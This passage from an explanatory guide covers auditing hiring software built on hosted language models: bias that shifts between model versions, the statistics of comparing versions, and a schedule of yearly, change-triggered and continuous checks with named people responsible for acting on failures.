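Some hiring software sends each résumé to a language model hosted by another company. The model's provider may replace it within months, and the employer may not notice. Software that requests a model by a general name may receive the new version automatically. Requesting a fixed version prevents this until the provider withdraws that version. After that, outsiders can no longer rerun the old test on it.

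The direction of the bias can change as well as its size. Gao and colleagues found that an OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white-sounding names and one from 2024 favoured Black-sounding names. An employer that used the 2024 model but relied on an audit of the 2023 one would have been looking for bias in the wrong direction.

The best time to compare two versions is while both are available, because the auditor can submit the same pairs of résumés to each. A change in bias is harder to measure than the bias itself. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the screener favoured men by 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Suppose its replacement favours men by 0.5 points, with the same margin. If the errors in the two tests are independent, the improvement of 1.5 points has a margin of about 2.8 (2 × √2), so the auditor can't conclude that the new version is fairer. Measuring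 the change as precisely as the original gap would take about twice as many pairs for each version. An employer deciding whether to accept an update should therefore first check whether the new version passes on its own.

### Yearly, triggered and continuous checks

Yearly audits, which Local Law 144 requires, are easy to plan and enforce. But if a provider replaces its model every four months, an audit done just after a replacement describes the current system for only a third of the year. Solarova and colleagues see a similar weakness in the EU's yearly audits of online platforms. The auditors use methods from financial auditing, which assume that a control that works today will work tomorrow unless someone deliberately changes it. But a platform's recommendations also depend on how users behave, so they can change even if nobody deliberately changes the system.

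An audit triggered by a change is better timed, but the auditor depends on someone to report the change. A developer may describe a major update as routine, and a gradual shift in who applies may never trigger an audit.

Continuous monitoring can catch gradual shifts, and it takes little extra work if the software already counts applicants and recommendations by group. The main drawback is false alarms. If an employer tests a fair system every month at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. A threshold of 0.4% reduces that to about 5%, but the employer will take longer to notice a modest gap. The developer or employer usually does the monitoring, so an outside auditor still needs to check their work.

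Brundage and colleagues recommend combining all three for the leading AI companies. They would use periodic audits for things that change slowly (such as management practices), reviews after major changes or incidents, and automatic monitoring for the rest. The same combination suits hiring software.

Before using the system, the employer should name an executive who can suspend it and who does not answer to the team that built or bought it. It should also test whatever would replace the system, since the fallback may be biased too. A schedule for the warehouse screener might be:

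| When | What to check | Who must act on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | The employer compares selection rates by group for each job, using the stricter threshold | The head of recruitment alerts the auditor within a week, and staff review the screener's rejections until the auditor reports |
| Before any change to the model, prompt or cut-off | The auditor runs saved and new test pairs on both versions | The named executive blocks the change |
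| After a correction for bias | The auditor runs a silent trial on new applications and checks every group, not just the one the correction was for | The named executive keeps the corrected version out of use |
| When the jobs, the applicants or the way staff use the scores change noticeably | The auditor recalculates the ratios for the affected jobs, including who gets an interview | The head of recruitment reverses the change in practice or stops using the scores for those jobs |
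| After a credible complaint | The auditor examines the relevant decisions within 30 days | The named executive suspends the screener for that job and has staff reconsider the applicants it rejected |
| Every year, even without an alarm | An outside auditor repeats the full audit and checks the monthly monitoring | The named executive publishes the result and sets a date for repair or withdrawal, and the regulator steps in if the employer misses it |
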